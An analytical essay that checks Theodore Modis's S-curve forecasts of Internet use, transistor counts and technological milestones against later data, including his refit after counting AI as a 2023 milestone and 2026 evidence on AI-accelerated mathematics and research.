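In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared that the boom in Internet use was over. At the time, 68 percent of Americans, 45 percent of Europeans and 8 percent of people elsewhere were online, and he thought significant growth outside the West was a couple of decades away. In the 2012 chapter, he reported figures of 67 percent for the European Union and 18 percent for the rest of the world. He thought that the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent, that the EU would not rise much above 67 percent, and that the rest of the world would level off at 33 percent in ten years.

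The EU ceiling was out of date when the chapter appeared. The EU was already at 67 percent in 2010, according to Trading Economics' *Last Internet Use* (2026), which reproduces Eurostat's series. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) gives a figure of 94 percent for 2025.

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, are online. Even if everyone in the United States and the EU uses the Internet, about 73 percent of people elsewhere must use it too, more than twice Modis's ceiling for the rest of the world. His American ceiling of 72 percent also looks far too low, because the average for high-income countries is 93 percent. The ITU counts anyone who has been online in the last three months, according to Our World in Data's *Share of individuals using the internet* (2026). Modis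 may have used a narrower definition, but that could hardly account for gaps this large.

Modis was right that Internet use would follow an S-curve, since no more than 100 percent of people can be online, but he mistook a temporary slowdown for the approach to a ceiling. Kurzweil replied that the number of people doing anything will obviously level off, and that the proper measure of communications is bits transmitted or bits per dollar.

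Modis also set the ceiling too low in his transistor forecast. He fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors per processor, on a graph whose linear scale ends at 10 billion. He constrained the curve to level off by the late 2020s, so the ceiling did not come from the data. In the text he allowed at most three more doublings, or a factor of eight. Intel's Poulson processor, which he cited as evidence for the S-curve, has 3.1 billion transistors, so even counting from that chip the limit would be about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion. That is almost five doublings from Poulson in eleven years, not much slower than the doubling every two years that Moore's law describes. Kurzweil had also expected Moore's law to reach the end of its S-curve before 2020, but he regarded transistor counts as one stage in a longer trend, so the error did less damage to his case.

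### Social restraint and machine intelligence

Modis's remaining arguments would apply even if technology could keep accelerating. One is that society restrains runaway trends, often without anyone intending it. His best evidence is a forecast about AIDS. Using data up to 1988, Modis predicted that the disease's share of American deaths would level off at 2.3 percent in the 1990s, while others feared for the survival of the species. The share leveled off near that value by 1995, then fell as treatment improved. He also noted that car accidents killed about 24 Americans per 100,000 each year for some sixty years after the mid-1920s, even though the number of cars kept growing.

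The AIDS forecast was a success for the S-curve, but it is weaker evidence for Modis's explanation, "subconscious collective concern". An epidemic also slows when most of the people at high risk have already caught the disease, or when individuals become more careful. In both examples, people could also see the deaths and respond to them, whereas faster computers do not cause such obvious harm.

For computing, Modis expected demand to run out instead, as it had for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. There is little sign of this yet. Econbrowser calls "gangbuster AI investment" a big contributor to American growth in 2026, although much of the spending goes to imports.

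In the 2006 review, Modis had also been less confident about society's self-control. Paul Boyer, the Nobel laureate who supplied one of his lists, had predicted that the next milestone would be "Human activities devastate species and the environment", followed by the disappearance of humans. Modis suspected that many scientists would agree with the first prediction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that society safeguards itself from runaway trends.

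Modis's last argument is that calculating quickly is not the same as being intelligent. Kurzweil agreed, but complained that Modis had ignored about a hundred pages on software in the book. Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

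Modis added that humans have a "physical intelligence", which lets their bodies grow, heal and fight disease. Machines would have to study people to learn how this works, and for that they would need bodies they could build and maintain themselves. He considered this circular because the machines would already need the knowledge they were seeking. But building a robot requires engineering, not an understanding of how human bodies heal, so the requirement isn't circular.

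Vinge, in his response to Modis, defined the Singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology. By this definition, a Singularity depends on how much computation and what software such intelligence requires, and whether technology will advance that far. A ceiling on computing power prevents it only if the ceiling is below the computation required. In 2006 Modis put the final ceiling for supercomputers below 10^25 operations per second, far short of Kurzweil's 10^50. But Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain is about 10^16, so a computer at Modis's ceiling could still be up to a billion times faster than the brain.

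## How the milestone forecasts have fared, and whether AI is the next milestone

Modis's milestone forecast gives dates, so it is easier to check than his arguments about ceilings, and he has checked it several times. In his 2020 update, he noted that the exponential fit predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had appeared. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022, he counted five missing milestones. There had been many small advances, he wrote, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He kept 2033 as the date of the next milestone and saw no reason to revise his conclusions.

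Modis extrapolated the missing dates himself. He attributed the exponential trend to supporters of the Singularity, but Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, do not come from the milestones and are still in the future. The exponential was also a weak comparison, because it puts infinitely many milestones in the years before the early 2020s and so had to fail. The logistic curve predicted no milestone before 2033, so the years without one did not really test it.

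### AI comes ten years early

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), Modis counted AI as a new milestone in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his 2025 paper, he dated the milestone to 2023, ranked it with the Internet and the printing press, and wrote that it "came ten years earlier" than his curve had indicated.

The 2022 forecast was less specific than that remark suggests. Modis wrote then that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, could make up the milestone of 2033. In 2025 he counted AI alone as the next milestone and moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the one after it, around 2050.

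If AI is the next milestone, the gap after the Internet was 28 years. The 2002 logistic predicted 38 years and the exponential 13. Korotayev's hyperbola, which had matched the gap after the transistor well, gives about 17. The logistic therefore came closest, and Modis can fairly say that it was more accurate than the exponential.

But the same 28-year gap is too short for the 2002 curve. A logistic life cycle peaks at its midpoint, at a height of Ma ÷ 4. With the 2002 constants, the maximum complexity is 0.1375 × 0.7735 ÷ 4, or 0.0266. The gap is one divided by the complexity, so the shortest gap on the curve is about 38 years. A 28-year gap means a complexity of 0.0357, a third above the curve's maximum. Single gaps scatter around any fitted curve, so Modis could have kept the old one and treated AI as an outlier, but he fitted a new curve.

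### The new curve and its later peak

For the refit, Modis dropped every milestone before the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago, which left 14. He argued that the earlier ones have too little complexity to affect the result. He kept three of the old lists: Sagan's, Boyer's and the one he had drawn up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. To these he added 25 events from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. In the end, four scientists, two of them laureates, looked over his list and suggested one or two additions each.

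Modis had 128 events and called 56 of them "major" because they occur at least twice in the data. Sagan and Boyer compiled their lists before 2002, so neither could have included the AI of 2023. The support for counting that AI as a milestone comes from Modis, from scientists who had already seen his list, and possibly from a chatbot that is itself an example of that AI.

| | 2002 curve | 2025 curve, all events |
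|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (milestone number) | 27.89 | 13.75 |
| Date of the peak | about 1990 | about 2016 |
| Highest possible complexity | 0.0266 | 0.0385 |
| Shortest possible gap | 38 years | 26 years |
| Milestone after the Internet | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Milestone after that | 2078 | 2052 |

The Internet is milestone 13 in the new numbering, so a midpoint of 13.75 lies three quarters of the way from 1995 to 2023. With only the major events, the midpoint is 13.71 and the next milestone falls in 2050. Modis took the similar results as a sign of robustness, but he also explained that they had to be similar because the major events largely determine the dates of the clusters in both versions. The reported constants also don't quite match the reported dates. For the full set of events, the constants give 2049 for the next milestone, while Modis's table lists 2052.

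Modis considers the old and new results largely compatible, because the two curves are equally wide and the Internet now comes just before the peak instead of at it. But in calendar time the peak has moved by 26 years, and each paper puts it roughly a decade before its own publication. One would expect this from the method, because a logistic drops visibly below an exponential only in the last one or two milestones before its midpoint. If the latest gaps shrink less than usual, the fit therefore puts the peak close to the latest milestone. If the next gap is again shorter, but not by as much as an exponential requires, the peak will move again.

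### Whether the gaps show a slowdown

Modis's May 2026 restatement uses the dates of the major events. The table compares the last five gaps between those events with his curve for them and with an exponential. He didn't fit an exponential to the new data, so the one here is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 13 gaps, weighted equally.

| Gap | Observed years | Logistic | Exponential |
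|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 287 | 318 | 354 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 103 | 149 | 154 |
| Modern physics to transistor, DNA, nuclear energy | 46 | 74 | 67 |
| Transistor to Internet | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Internet to AI | 28 | 29 | 13 |

No observed gap is longer than the one before it, and the last is the shortest, so the gaps do not show milestones becoming rarer. But the acceleration has weakened. Over the whole series, each gap is on average a little less than half as long as the previous one. If the gap of 103 years had halved three times, the latest would have been 13 years, not 28. Modis accurately calls this a "slowing down of the time compression". The dates he gets from all 128 events give gaps of 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, with no flat stretch.

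The logistic matches the last two gaps much better than the exponential does. This is the best evidence for the logistic in the new data, but it isn't strong evidence. The exponential makes the final gap too short by a factor of 2.2, but it makes the gap between agriculture and writing too long by almost the same factor, so the final error isn't unusually large for it. The logistic also has an extra constant, which lets it bend to fit the most recent points.

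Modis now reports an R-squared of about 0.98 between the curve and the data instead of chi-square, although he had criticised Kurzweil for relying on R-squared. He also checks that the fitted and observed values agree in size, which addresses part of his own objection. But nearly all the variation comes from the four most recent complexity values, because the others are close to zero on this scale. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass close to four points even if it is the wrong curve.

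### Complexity as the derivative of entropy

Since 2022 Modis has also offered a theoretical reason to expect a decline. In Modis's definitions, entropy is the information content of a system, and complexity is its capacity to take in information at a given time. Entropy is then what accumulates as complexity acts over time, and complexity is the rate at which entropy grows:

C = dS/dt

If entropy S follows an S-curve, complexity C follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when entropy is growing fastest. Modis illustrates this with an example from the physicist Sean Carroll. Cream resting on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but complicated swirls form in between, while entropy is still rising.

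Modis says the equation follows from his chosen definitions and "cannot be rigorously generalized in all cases". In equilibrium, entropy stops changing, so the equation would give a complexity of exactly zero, which he regards as wrong. The coffee example describes a closed system, but he acknowledges that his milestones belong to an open one. He therefore claims only qualitative insight.

The equation gives no date for the peak. Modis applies it to the solar system, whose complexity should peak roughly halfway through the sun's life, which is "not far from our times" on a cosmic timescale. That timescale is too coarse to distinguish a peak in 1990 from one in 2016 or the year 100,000.

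The entropy argument also changed what Modis says will decline. His formula gives the complexity each milestone adds. In 2002 he concluded that these additions would come more slowly, which means total complexity keeps growing towards a ceiling. In the later papers he treats the additions as complexity itself and their running total as entropy, and forecasts that complexity will fall. Yet the 2025 paper still describes each milestone as increasing the system's complexity. A total cannot fall while every addition is positive, so the data support at most the 2002 conclusion.

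Modis is more cautious in parts of his 2026 restatement. He calls the milestones a "heuristic indicator" of complexity and leaves open whether acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. But later in the same paper he writes of the curve's "inevitable descent".

### What belongs to the AI milestone

Modis's method depends heavily on what counts as a milestone, as the case of AI shows. He dates an event to when it began to affect society significantly, so he puts the Internet in 1995 and AI in 2023, although computer scientists had worked on both for decades. For recent events, he has to judge those effects while they are still unfolding. If he had waited for AI that can do the work of scientists, he might have dated the milestone close to 2033 and counted his forecast a success.

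Modis's full entry for the milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". In 2012 he doubted that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years, though social media already had hundreds of millions of users by 2010. If he had made social media a separate milestone in 2009, the 28-year gap would have become two gaps of 14 years. The first would have matched the exponential fit almost exactly, and the exponential's first missing milestone would not have been missing.

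The complexity a milestone adds depends on when the next one comes. AI will have added slightly more complexity than the Internet did if the next milestone comes in 2050, and slightly less if it comes in 2052. This explains why the 2023 preprint, which gives 2052, put AI's contribution below the Internet's, while the 2025 paper, which also gives 2050, puts it above.

Later advances raise the same problem. Modis's transistor cluster is broad enough to include the founding of the United Nations. By that standard, whatever AI achieves in the next decade or two could count as part of the 2023 milestone. But the more achievements the AI milestone includes, the harder it is to maintain that it is only as important as the others, as the formula requires. Later advances could instead be separate milestones, since Modis gives the Internet its own milestone even though it could not exist without the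 transistor.

### The pace of AI in late 2026

The refit implies almost no slowdown for now. With its published constants, the gap between AI and the next milestone is about four months longer than the shortest gap the curve allows. Fast progress in 2026 therefore doesn't contradict the curve unless it produces a new milestone. Such progress is still relevant to the broader claim that change has passed its peak and Modis's "diminishing returns" are about to set in.

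Mathematics has sped up more clearly than any other field. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been resolved in the six months before the post. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a whole year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

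The solutions are also cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day in October, and that 63 percent of the results were full solutions. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

Djbinder's count can't keep rising at this rate, because fewer than 68 problems are left on the list, enough for no more than about a year at the recent pace. The count will then trace an S-curve, but only because the list is finite, and mathematicians can pose new problems. Physics is a better precedent for Modis. In *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, LePoire finds that fundamental discoveries in physics came fastest in the early to mid twentieth century and have slowed since. He expects technology as a whole to follow a similar course, as did the growth rate of world population,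 which peaked in the 1960s.

The case for further acceleration depends on AI speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work. METR's *Independent Assessment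 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Largely because of this estimate, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so much acceleration by November 2026 was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model, and they have not settled on an explanation for the error. This is a reason to treat the new dates with care, especially since they depend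 so heavily on one estimate for one company.

Automated research would also weaken one of Modis's reasons to expect a slowdown. He notes that world population growth peaked in 1997 and suggests that innovation follows population growth by about 25 years, the time it takes for newborns to become old enough to contribute. If AI systems do much of the research, its pace would depend far less on how many people were born a generation ago.

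### What would refute the refit

The shortest possible gap on the new curve is about 26 years, so a milestone as important as the Internet or AI that arrived well before 2049 would refute it. The 2002 curve had a minimum gap of 38 years, and the observed gap was 28. A miss of the same proportion would now put the next milestone in the early 2040s, so a milestone in the 2030s would be a larger miss than the one that led to the refit. The exponential fitted to the same 13 gaps puts the next milestone in about 2028.

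The AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would come four years after the AI milestone, and Kurzweil's Singularity would come 22 years after it. Either would contradict the curve if it counted as a separate milestone, but Modis could treat it as a continuation of AI. He could less easily do that with the achievements he named for the middle of the century, in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. If those arrive together in the 2030s, the curve will have failed by his own description of the next milestone.
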